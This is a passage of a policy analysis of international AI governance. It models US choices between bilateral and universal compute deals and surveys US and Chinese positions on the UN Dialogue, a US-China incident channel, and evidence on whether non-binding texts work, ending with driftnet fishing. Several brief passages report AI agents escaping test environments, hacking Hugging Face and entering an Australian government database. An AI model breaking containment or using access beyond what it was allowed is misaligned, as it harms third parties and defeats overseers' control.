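The United States holds 72 of 100 points of compute, China 10 and all other countries 18. An agreement restrains how its members use their compute. The United States gains 1.5 for each Chinese point restrained, because China is its main rival, but only 0.25 for each point restrained in other countries, because many of them are friendly and American companies already run much of their capacity.

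The United States also loses something by accepting limits. It loses 12 under a deal with China alone and 20 under a universal deal. The universal loss is larger because many more governments want something in return, such as access to chips, and because the United States gives up more freedom to change course.

The United States gains 10 × 1.5 = 15 from the bilateral deal and gives up 12, for a net gain of 3. From the universal deal it gains the same 15 plus 18 × 0.25 = 4.5, or 19.5 in total, but gives up 20. That is a net loss of 0.5, so the United States would prefer no deal to the universal one.

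Two changes reverse the choice. In the first, the other countries add benefits worth 5 to the universal deal, perhaps through supplies or market access that the United States could not get otherwise. In the second, compute is more widely spread, with 40 points in the United States, 10 in China and 50 elsewhere.

| Case | Bilateral deal | Universal deal | US choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute split 72/10/18 | 15 − 12 = 3 | 19.5 − 20 = −0.5 | Bilateral |
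| Same split, others add 5 | 15 − 12 = 3 | 24.5 − 20 = 4.5 | Universal |
| Compute split 40/10/50 | 15 − 12 = 3 | 27.5 − 20 = 7.5 | Universal |

How much the others have to add depends on the United States' outside option. An extra 0.5 would make the universal deal no worse than no deal, but the United States would still prefer the bilateral deal unless the others added more than 3.5. This assumes that China would sign a bilateral deal. If China insisted on the UN instead, anything above 0.5 would be enough. China can therefore affect how good the American outside option is.

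In the 40/10/50 case, the United States gains more from a universal deal because there is much more foreign compute to restrain, but the deal may also be harder to get. Drezner acknowledged in Cato Unbound's *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (2007) that agreement is harder with more great powers. In another Cato Unbound essay, he expected those powers to create more forums and shop around among them. If compute is spread out, the United States could be willing to sign a deal but countries could be unable to agree on which forum to use.

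A less ambitious text could help. In *Modesty May Pay*, Finus and Maus modelled environmental treaties and found that modest targets can attract more members and make a treaty more successful, though it still falls short of the ideal. In the example, suppose that halving the restraint halves the benefits but cuts the costs to a quarter, because the first limits are the easiest to accept. The bilateral deal is then worth 7.5 − 3 = 4.5 and the universal one 9.75 − 5 = 4.75, so the universal deal is slightly better without anyone adding anything to it.

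### What the numbers leave out

In **domestic politics**, an agreement usually burdens different people from those it benefits, which the example leaves out by treating the United States as a single decision-maker. Drezner expected coordination to fail where powerful domestic groups have invested heavily in existing arrangements, since they have the most to lose from new rules. American technology companies are spending heavily on data centres, so limits are probably becoming harder to accept politically. An administration may also gain votes by rejecting a UN deal, whatever it contains.

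**Companies** might welcome a limit that also binds all their rivals, even if they would oppose one that binds them alone. Their support would make a deal easier for the US government to accept. Microsoft and Meta took part in the Dialogue's launch although the US government stayed away, according to the think tank CSIS, which saw reputation and new business among their likely motives.

The **fear of accidents** could matter more than either. In the example, the United States gains only when others hold back, and loses by restraining itself. A government that feared losing control of a model in an American laboratory would see some benefit in limiting its own 72 points. But it could do that by passing a law, without the UN. Fear of accidents is a reason for a universal forum only if the accidents could happen in many countries.

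That possibility is part of the uncertainty about the values, and it could change the result. If the United States valued restraint on other countries' compute at 0.45 a point instead of 0.25, the universal deal would be worth 3.1, slightly more than the bilateral one. The value of Chinese restraint doesn't affect which deal is better, because both include it, but if that value were below 1.2 a point, the United States would want neither.

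Nobody knows the true values, so officials have to estimate them from evidence about how dangerous AI is and how fast it will spread. A body that changed those estimates could change the decision without offering the United States anything.

### The case for binding oneself early

Drezner and Gruber explain why a strong state can avoid rules it dislikes, but Robert Keohane and John Ikenberry, both scholars of international institutions, explain why it might still want some rules.

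Keohane (2010) argues in *Stephen Krasner* that institutions set standards, monitor what states do and let a state give others reliable information about itself, which makes its promises more credible. A government that wants China to believe it has stopped a training run needs some way to prove it. Keohane also thinks that power without authority takes more effort to exercise and is hard to sustain, because people who see a ruler as legitimate need less coercion.

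In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what leading states do after winning a major war. Such a state can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. If it builds institutions, it gives up some freedom now, and in return the weaker states accept rules that will still favour it after its power declines. Ikenberry's main example is the United States between 1944 and 1951, when it helped create the UN, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO. It tried to bind other states while keeping as much of its own freedom as possible, but it did accept some limits.

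Ikenberry argues that the wider the gap between a leading state and weaker ones, the more able the leader is to give up short-term gains, and the more the weaker states want protection from it. On this view, the United States' 72% share of compute is a reason for it to make rules now.

A veto makes a rule hard to adopt, but it can also make the rule hard to repeal later. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions on Iraq. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions in 1990, and once they were in force, any permanent member could veto their removal. If the United States agreed on AI rules while it led, it could defend them in the same way after losing that lead.

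Adding a second period to the worked example gives a rough idea of how sure the United States would need to be that its lead will fade before it chose to sign the universal deal early. Compute starts at 72/10/18 and then either stays there or moves to 40/10/50. If the United States signs the universal deal at the start and cannot leave, it gets −0.5 in the first period. In the second, it gets 7.5 if its lead fades or −0.5 if its lead lasts, for a total of 7 or −1. If it takes the bilateral deal instead, it gets 3 in each period, or 6 in total, assuming that the others will not offer it good terms later. Signing early is the better choice only if the United States is at least 88% sure that its lead will fade, or about 58% sure if the second period counts three times as much as the first.

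The assumption about later terms matters a lot. If the United States could join later on terms worth 7.5, it would get 10.5 by waiting and have no reason to sign early. Self-binding is worthwhile when the first rules are hard to rewrite and latecomers must accept them as they are.

The institutionalist reply holds if the leading state expects to decline, the rules will outlast its lead, and they also bind the states likely to catch up. The last condition is the best argument for a universal forum over a deal with China alone, because nobody can be sure which countries will have large amounts of compute in ten years.

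The other two conditions are not in place. The American share of compute is still rising, so the US government has little reason to plan for decline. The Dialogue also has no binding rules, so the United States cannot use it to lock in its advantage, because the states that succeed it as leader would be free to ignore the text.

There are also doubts about whether institutions restrain strong states at all. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised Ikenberry's history but was sceptical of his idea of "binding institutions". In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) returned to the theory in light of the Iraq War, which the United States started in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation.

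Leaders may also fail to see the bargain while they are strong. English kings in the seventeenth century could not borrow enough money because lenders knew that a sovereign could refuse to repay. Giving power to parliament and independent judges allowed later monarchs to borrow more. But Moe notes that the kings of the time fought the change, and it took violence and revolution to settle it.

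## How have the United States and China treated the UN forums?

The United States led the UN's first resolution on AI in 2024 but has opposed UN governance of AI since 2025. China has supported UN governance throughout. But the two governments worked outside the UN in September 2026 when they arranged a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

### The American reversal

Until 2025, US administrations of both parties signed international texts on AI fairly readily. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, according to CSIS. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and a Council of Europe treaty on AI in 2024.

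In March 2024 the United States also led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. Its title referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and the same words now describe the first subject in the Dialogue's mandate. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. In a statement to that meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance.

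The US position changed in February 2025, when the second Trump administration declined to sign the Paris AI summit's non-binding declaration, which China signed. American officials did not yet reject global governance outright. In August they let resolution 79/325, which created the Dialogue, pass without asking for a vote.

A month later the American position was much firmer. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No American official took part when the UN launched the Dialogue the next day.

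In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Scientific Panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. At the AI summit in New Delhi that month, Kratsios said the administration would "totally reject" global governance of AI, although the United States reportedly endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration.

The American speaker in Geneva in July was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. According to Tanner and colleagues, she talked about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

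The administration refused the non-binding text in Paris but, if the reports are right, accepted the one in New Delhi, so it evidently does not object to all such texts. Its opposition has been most consistent at the UN.

### The administration's reasons

The main stated reason is that global rules would slow innovation and the spread of American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that they are exposed to the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence.

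Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that the administration instead wanted American AI to become the global benchmark and would help partners build their own AI systems on secure American infrastructure.

The objection is partly reasonable. A government that leads in a technology has grounds to worry about a forum where its main rival has many friends, and CSIS itself expects that norms made by international consensus would dilute American influence. But the Dialogue has no power to make rules, so "centralized control" describes it poorly. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Dialogue might become.

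Another reason Kratsios gave in 2025 was doubt about the danger. He called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The administration has since shifted somewhat. By November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was speaking of shared risks from advanced AI and the need for quick warnings after serious incidents.

The administration became more concerned about AI risk but no friendlier to the UN. Even if the Scientific Panel's evidence convinces US officials that AI is dangerous, they may talk directly to China rather than join a universal agreement.

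### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would put the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

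The timing of the meeting helped France's case. Days earlier, the Scientific Panel had described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database. Both incidents appear in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

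Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, also spoke and warned about AI that operates outside human control.

Kratsios accepted that governments should talk, but warned that international dialogue, "in this forum and in others", could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". China's ambassador called for shared global governance.

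AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five four years earlier, but few governments took the American side that week. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as lonely in insisting that American AI development must speed up without government ground rules. According to Gold, even Chinese leader Xi Jinping took a different position from Trump, who called for leaving AI "exactly where it is."

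### Pax Silica

The United States has put more diplomatic work into its own group, Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, and the Dialogue's future texts will also be non-binding.

At its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten partners joined, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Chile, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement on the opportunities of AI. Tanner and colleagues describe a funding notice, issued on 1 July, for three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips and critical minerals. Panama's ports and customs authorities are to test it first.

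Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who presented the joint statement, rejected a global governance framework for AI at the summit. He said governments should look at AI "through the lens of opportunity", as reported in Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that countries should aim for "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs, rather than try to control every layer of the supply chain at home.

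Partners could see a weakness in the offer because, on the day Helberg spoke, the US government was still blocking foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5.

Several governments nevertheless belong to Pax Silica and support the Dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that created the Dialogue, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired its first session. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica ten days before the Geneva meeting. They can ask for access to technology through Pax Silica and for a say over it through the Dialogue, and the United States does not seem to have made them choose between the two.

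Pax Silica also shows what the administration wants from non-binding agreements. Its members agree to cooperate more on supply and investment, and the United States decides whom to invite. Its aims do not include restraining frontier AI development.

### An alert channel with China

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit on the same day that Kratsios warned the Security Council about drift. The two governments had talked about AI earlier in September. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

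By the end of the visit on 25 September, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Both sides published statements the next day. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), China described talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

The United States and China use different names for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that the two leaders had agreed to prefer "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

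The two governments also describe its work differently. Bessent gave the American description in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He also expected the alert channel to help each side avoid misunderstanding the other. China's public summary did not mention testing before release.

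The channel is not very useful yet, as far as anyone outside the two governments can tell. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

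If an American company's test agents escaped and started probing servers in Shanghai, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American data centres. A message from Washington within an hour could prevent a dangerous reaction, but only if American officials had heard about the escape, agreed that it was serious enough to report, and knew whom to call.

A bilateral channel also leaves out other countries. Australia would learn nothing from it about incidents like the one in its health statistics database, which happened in June 2026 during OpenAI's internal training and testing. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Countries in Australia's position have good reason to want a wider arrangement, and the Dialogue is one of the few places where they can ask for one.

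### Shenzhen in November, Miami in December

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific economic group APEC, would advance the dialogue. The two leaders did discuss AI there on 19 November, but no account has appeared of a session in which specialists compared testing methods.

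By Bessent's account, the meeting produced one result on AI, an agreement between Trump and Xi that people should stay involved in military decisions that use it. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would allow an AI system to act alone in smaller operations.

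Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but neither includes a way to check compliance. The Dialogue could not have produced the new understanding because military AI is outside its scope.

In November, Trump accepted some limits on AI but opposed strong regulation, which explains how his administration can negotiate with China and still oppose global rules. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). In September he had been reluctant to add any. In Shenzhen he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). *Trump rejects global AI regulation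 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts his position with Xi's call for the technology to stay under human control.

Talking about safety did not soften American policy on compute either. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing abroad. The rule also requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen but reached no agreement on technology.

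Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The agenda reported so far is trade, specifically the final terms of some tariff cuts and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The trade agenda could also affect the AI talks, because China has placed them under the same trade negotiations. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thinks the two sides may prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm trade.

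### China's support for the UN

China's position has changed much less. It signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations, led a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, and backed the Dialogue from the start. After the American refusals of September 2026, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) still described China as open to international oversight within a UN framework.

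China's stated reasons are fairness and access. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the Security Council in 2025 that norms and standards should come from international consensus. China's delegation said that AI governance should not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Ma also attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls.

These arguments serve China's interests, and CSIS thinks the Chinese leadership sees UN governance as a chance to reduce the American lead and gain soft power. The arguments could still be sincere and right. Most governments that came to Geneva wanted better access to AI, and China is offering to support them in a forum where the United States mostly is not.

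Supporting the Dialogue also requires little of China, because the Dialogue cannot bind Chinese developers. Its emphasis on capacity-building and open models suits China, whose companies release many open-weight models. If the Dialogue ever produced a norm against "technological barriers", the United States would have to explain its export controls, while China would have little to change.

China's support would mean more if it accepted a text that constrained its own companies, such as one asking frontier developers to publish safety test results or report serious incidents to the UN. China could propose one in the consultations before the New York session.

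China is building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit. The next year, at a conference in Shanghai that opened ten days after the Geneva session ended, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

Critics complain that the organization offers few commitments, and Chinese officials' own descriptions of it support that complaint. They describe a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, which could work well without any member restricting its training runs. The Chinese planning agency's two publications at the conference have a similar emphasis. One is a collection of successful uses of AI in more than 20 countries, and the other is an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, one of which is security governance.

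The signatories make up 15% of the UN's members. Chinese officials call the UN the main stage for AI governance, so the reason for a second organization, based in Shanghai, is unclear. It could carry out practical projects that the UN has no money for, serve as a fallback if the Dialogue ends in 2027, or give China more say over the agenda. Tanner and colleagues take it as a sign that China wants an alternative institutional structure. If so, both governments are choosing the forums that suit them, much as Drezner expected great powers to do.

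### Does the United States think the forum matters?

The American record can be read in two ways. The Dialogue may be irrelevant to the United States, which ignores it and works through other channels. Or the administration may be working against UN governance because it expects non-binding norms to have effects later. The second reading would be better news for the Dialogue, since governments rarely spend effort resisting something harmless.

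Most of the evidence that the UN forums are irrelevant concerns the Dialogue. The United States has acted as if it expects little to come of the Dialogue. It let the founding resolution pass, skipped the launch and sent an adviser to Geneva, and it does not seem to have asked its Pax Silica partners to stay away.

The votes and speeches elsewhere are harder to explain that way. The Scientific Panel can only write reports, yet the United States voted against appointing its members even though this left it almost completely isolated. Kratsios also went to the Security Council two years in a row to oppose global governance. The United States could veto any binding decision there, so his warning about "drift" makes most sense as a concern that repeated discussion would create expectations that other governments would later treat as rules.

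The United States may have opposed the UN's AI texts for reasons that have little to do with AI. The administration distrusts the UN in general and has also chosen to leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO. A speech against global governance pleases its supporters at home and has almost no downside. Comparing American votes on AI with American votes on UN texts about less important technologies would help test this explanation. If the United States opposes them all at about the same rate, its opposition to the AI texts is not a sign that it fears AI norms in particular.

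The next year should provide better evidence, because the Dialogue will have a text to negotiate and then a decision on its own survival.

| What to watch | If the Dialogue is irrelevant to the United States | If the United States expects norms to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations before the New York session in May 2027 | It sends junior officials, or nobody, and leaves the wording to others | It sends senior negotiators and fights over particular phrases |
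| Private talks with Pax Silica partners | The Dialogue hardly comes up | It asks them to oppose or weaken the text |
| The Assembly's review from September 2027 | It lets the Dialogue continue without a fight | It tries to end the Dialogue or narrow its mandate |

The private talks would be the most informative of these, because asking an ally for a favour uses up goodwill and giving a speech does not. They are also the hardest to observe, since outsiders would probably learn of them only from leaks or from an unexplained change in a partner's position.

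The evidence so far suggests that the US administration considers the Dialogue minor but thinks UN governance of AI is worth some effort to prevent. The Dialogue meets for two days a year and produces no agreed text, so the administration has little to resist. That could change quickly if the draft understandings for New York mention frontier models.

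## How can a text that binds nobody change what states and companies do?

A non-binding text can change behaviour if someone who already has power, such as a legislature, a bank or a large customer, has a reason to use it. This can happen in several ways, and the concentration of compute weakens some of them far more than others.

### Coordination and shared evidence

A non-binding text can most easily coordinate people who already want a common standard. Suppose a developer in California sells its model in forty countries, and each wants serious incidents reported on its own form. If the governments agree on one form at the UN, they don't each have to design one, and the developer doesn't have to fill in forty different ones. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because leaving it would only create more work.

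Coordination needs parties who care more about having a common standard than about which one they get. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of studies, some researchers call an environmental problem "benign" when everyone wants the same outcome and increasingly "malign" as the parties want different things. Some of them consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. Salt pollution in shared rivers is malign, because upstream countries would pay for cleaner water that downstream countries enjoy. A common form for reporting incidents is close to the benign end. A limit on training runs is malign, because a few American companies would bear most of the burden.

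At least one AI standard has already spread this way. *What Does AI Success Look Like* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) traces the G20's recommendation on AI to the one the OECD adopted in 2019. The G20 includes China and India, which do not belong to the OECD, so the OECD's principles reached governments outside the group that wrote them.

Concentrated compute does little to prevent coordination, but it affects whose standard gets adopted. The American companies that build most frontier models also have the most experience testing them, and other governments may find it easiest to copy their methods. A common text agreed in New York could therefore spread American practice, which is roughly what the US administration says it wants.

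Shared evidence can change policy by changing what officials believe. When a body they trust publishes a finding that changes their view of a danger, they want a different policy for their own reasons. The Dialogue tries to do this through the Scientific Panel. The evidence has to be credible to the officials who make the decisions and tell them something new.

The concentration of compute makes such evidence harder to collect, since a few companies hold most of the test results, but it doesn't make officials harder to persuade. A persuaded government needs no outside pressure to act. In the worked example of the American choice between agreements, a modest rise in the value of restraint abroad was enough to make a universal deal more attractive than a bilateral one. But a persuaded government may act outside the dialogue, as the United States did when it set up its alert channel with China.

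### Reputation and the spread of norms

Reputation can influence governments when someone publishes a record of which ones follow a norm, voters or allies think less of those that do not, and leaders change their policies to avoid losing support or being embarrassed. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives three motives for responding to this peer pressure: citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it, leaders want to show that their country belongs, and leaders want to think well of themselves. Campaigners exploit these motives by pointing to the gap between what a government has promised and what it does.

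Critics at the UN can point to few promises of this kind from the US government. It openly rejects global governance of AI, and foreign criticism may please its supporters. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly, and the United States, with 72% of the world's AI compute, does not fit that description well. The small number of frontier developers also protects the companies somewhat, because a customer who disapproves of one has few alternatives. Still, companies that have published safety promises are easier to embarrass than a government that has made few.

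Norms can also spread from state to state until holding out becomes unusual. Finnemore and Sikkink divide the process into three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a norm. If enough do, others follow quickly in a "cascade", often without any pressure at home. Eventually people take the norm for granted. Many norms never get past the first stage.

From cases like women's suffrage and the ban on landmines, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it. The campaign for women's suffrage began in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those that existed. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The landmine ban spread much faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, again roughly a third, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty that December.

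The Dialogue could easily find 65 governments, a third of the UN's members, to support a text on frontier safety. But it is much easier for governments to approve a text than to adopt the behaviour it describes. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics won the support of 193 countries, and Golpayegani and colleagues think the non-binding status of such texts has limited their practical effect.

It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. For landmines, the critical states were those that produced and used them, so the decisions by Britain and France in 1997 to support the treaty banning them probably counted for more than those of countries with no mines. The United States refused to support the treaty, but the norm spread anyway.

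That precedent is less encouraging for AI than it looks, because each country that gave up landmines made some fields safer, whatever the United States did. But if 150 countries that have never trained a frontier model agree to train them carefully, nothing changes in the data centres where training happens.

One way to account for differences between members is to weight them instead of counting them. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* scores the membership of environmental treaties by the members' share of world GDP. The convention on biodiversity, which the United States has not joined, scores 0.714 out of 1. If members were weighted by compute, an AI agreement that every country except the United States joined would score about 0.28.

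### Courts, campaigners and parliaments

International norms can also work from inside a country. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), by the political scientist Beth Simmons, found that human rights treaties matter mainly because local people use them. A treaty can put a subject on the legislature's agenda, give a plaintiff an argument in court, or give campaigners a demand that their government has already accepted. Simmons found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people still had rights to win and some freedom to fight for them.

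Her treaties were binding, which gave plaintiffs a stronger basis for their claims than a UN declaration would. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that the World Health Organization's binding tobacco convention was very important to Uruguay's defence of a tobacco control measure before a tribunal. A government facing a similar challenge to its AI law could cite a common understanding from New York as evidence that the law was reasonable, but it could not claim that it had an obligation to pass it.

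A non-binding text may have more influence because most frontier developers are in the United States. If Congress, an American court or a large state legislature adopted a norm from the text, that norm could reach nearly all of them at once. But people in the United States have to want the norm enough to fight for it, and a text from a body their government dismisses may not help them much.

A parliament can also copy a non-binding text into law, which makes it binding in that country. This requires legislators willing to pass the law and officials able to enforce it. A foreign law can set conditions for selling a model in that country's market, and a developer may change its testing everywhere to avoid keeping two versions. But the foreign government cannot inspect a training run in Tennessee, and if its market is small, the developer can leave.

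### What studies of treaties have found

Researchers have studied treaties much more than soft law. Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, led a ten-year review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers, according to his account in Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, he explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*.

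Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Some others may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. That result deserves caution because almost every country has ratified the convention, which leaves researchers few countries outside it for comparison.

According to the review, the treaties that worked did so mostly by changing expectations about proper behaviour, and slower legal processes mattered less. If so, being non-binding weakens a text less than one might think. But enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to improve treaties outside trade and finance. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend it for environmental treaties, among others. Soft law has no enforcement of its own,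 so someone else has to supply it.

Trade agreements have an unusual advantage because each member gives up something the others want. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights, where a government gains little from another's compliance and has nothing comparable to withdraw in return. In disarmament, every state has an interest in each promise being kept, and treaties often rely on independent inspectors. Limits on frontier training look more like disarmament than trade, because a country like Kenya cannot punish an American breach by training a dangerous model of its own.

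Direct evidence on soft law is mixed. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries that are short of them. Researchers questioned well-placed people in four high-income countries eleven months after the code was adopted and again after four years. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*. Interviews can miss gradual effects, but the incentives resemble those in AI, because the code was meant to get countries that benefited from a practice to restrain it for the sake of others.

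David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff were more optimistic in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), a collection of case studies they edited. Governments mostly kept their binding commitments, but often because they had promised only what they knew they could deliver. Non-binding declarations let them aim higher. For example, North Sea ministers promised in a 1987 declaration to halve certain pollutants by 1995, and such declarations did more to change national policy than the binding conventions before them.

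The North Sea governments wanted cleaner water but worried about missing a legally binding target. Soft law suits governments in that position, but it is much less effective with governments that oppose the target itself.

All of this research has a selection problem, because states tend to sign what they already intend to do. Suppose 40 of 100 governments plan to require safety tests for AI in hospitals. The UN then adopts a declaration recommending such tests, and only those 40 sign it and carry out their plans. All of the signatories now require the tests and none of the other governments do, even though the declaration didn't change what any government did.

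Researchers try to correct for this by comparing signatories with similar states that did not sign, or with their own earlier behaviour. Neither method is perfect, since a government may sign because it has just changed its mind. The problem is probably worse for soft law. Signing is so easy that even governments with no intention of acting do it, so researchers can infer very little from a signature. The most useful cases are therefore those where a government clearly meant to do one thing and did another after the text appeared.

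### How the General Assembly ended most driftnet fishing

High-seas driftnet fishing is one of those cases. A large driftnet hangs near the surface, sometimes stretching more than 48 kilometres, and traps whatever swims into it. According to Miyaoka's *State-Society Relations Under Foreign Pressure* (2016), Japan had the largest fleet in the summer of 1989 and did not intend to give it up. That June, South Pacific countries asked Japan to cut back, and it refused.

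That autumn, the United States and Japan submitted rival drafts to a committee of the General Assembly, which they had never done on any subject. In December the Assembly adopted *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989). It recommended a moratorium by 30 June 1992, with an exception if governments could prevent the damage. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to keep fishing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Driftnet Fishing Issue Still Tangled* noted of the American draft.

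The exception gave both sides a reason to collect data. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea let foreign observers onto their ships under agreements with the United States, and satellites tracked the ships. A letter to Taiwan's representative in Washington about its agreement, now in the Marine Mammal Commission's treaty collection, cited the UN resolution's concern. A US government study found that a tenth of the driftnet ships had killed 1,758 whales and dolphins, 30,464 seabirds and more than 3 million unwanted fish, as well as tuna and sharks. Japan's fishing industry tried to dismiss the figures as foreign propaganda, but Japan could not easily do so because scientists from several countries had reviewed the data together in Canada in June 1991.

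Japan gave up little in its early concessions. In July 1990 it announced that it would stop driftnet fishing in the South Pacific, well before the UN's date, hoping to continue in the North Pacific. Its boats had caught about 10,000 tons of tuna in a season in the South Pacific, compared with 141,000 tons of squid a year in the north.

The expensive concessions came only after the United States threatened sanctions. For twenty months Taiwan said it respected the UN resolution "in principle" without deciding to obey it. In August 1991, under threat of American trade sanctions, it promised to stop using drift nets by the following July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Agrees to Ban Drift Nets*. By that autumn the US Senate had also approved a bill requiring sanctions on countries that kept using the nets.

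In Tokyo the issue moved from the Fisheries Agency, which wanted to protect the fleet, to the Foreign Ministry, which cared more about relations with the United States. President Bush was due to visit and wanted an environmental achievement for his 1992 campaign. Japan gave in on 26 November, which stunned the squid fishermen's association. One source told the Los Angeles Times that the decision followed "intensive pressure" from two members of Bush's cabinet (*Japan Fishing Industry to Halt Use of Drift Nets*).

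On 20 December 1991, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/215 by consensus. It called on governments to halve driftnet fishing by the end of June 1992 and stop it on the high seas by the end of that year. The resolution had no means of enforcement, but even Japan, Taiwan and South Korea agreed to abide by it, according to the Bangor Daily News' *U.N. bans drift nets*.

Congress then supplied the enforcement. Under a law of November 1992, the Commerce Secretary identifies countries whose boats still use large driftnets on the high seas, and a series of steps follows:

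1. The United States closes its ports to that country's driftnet boats.
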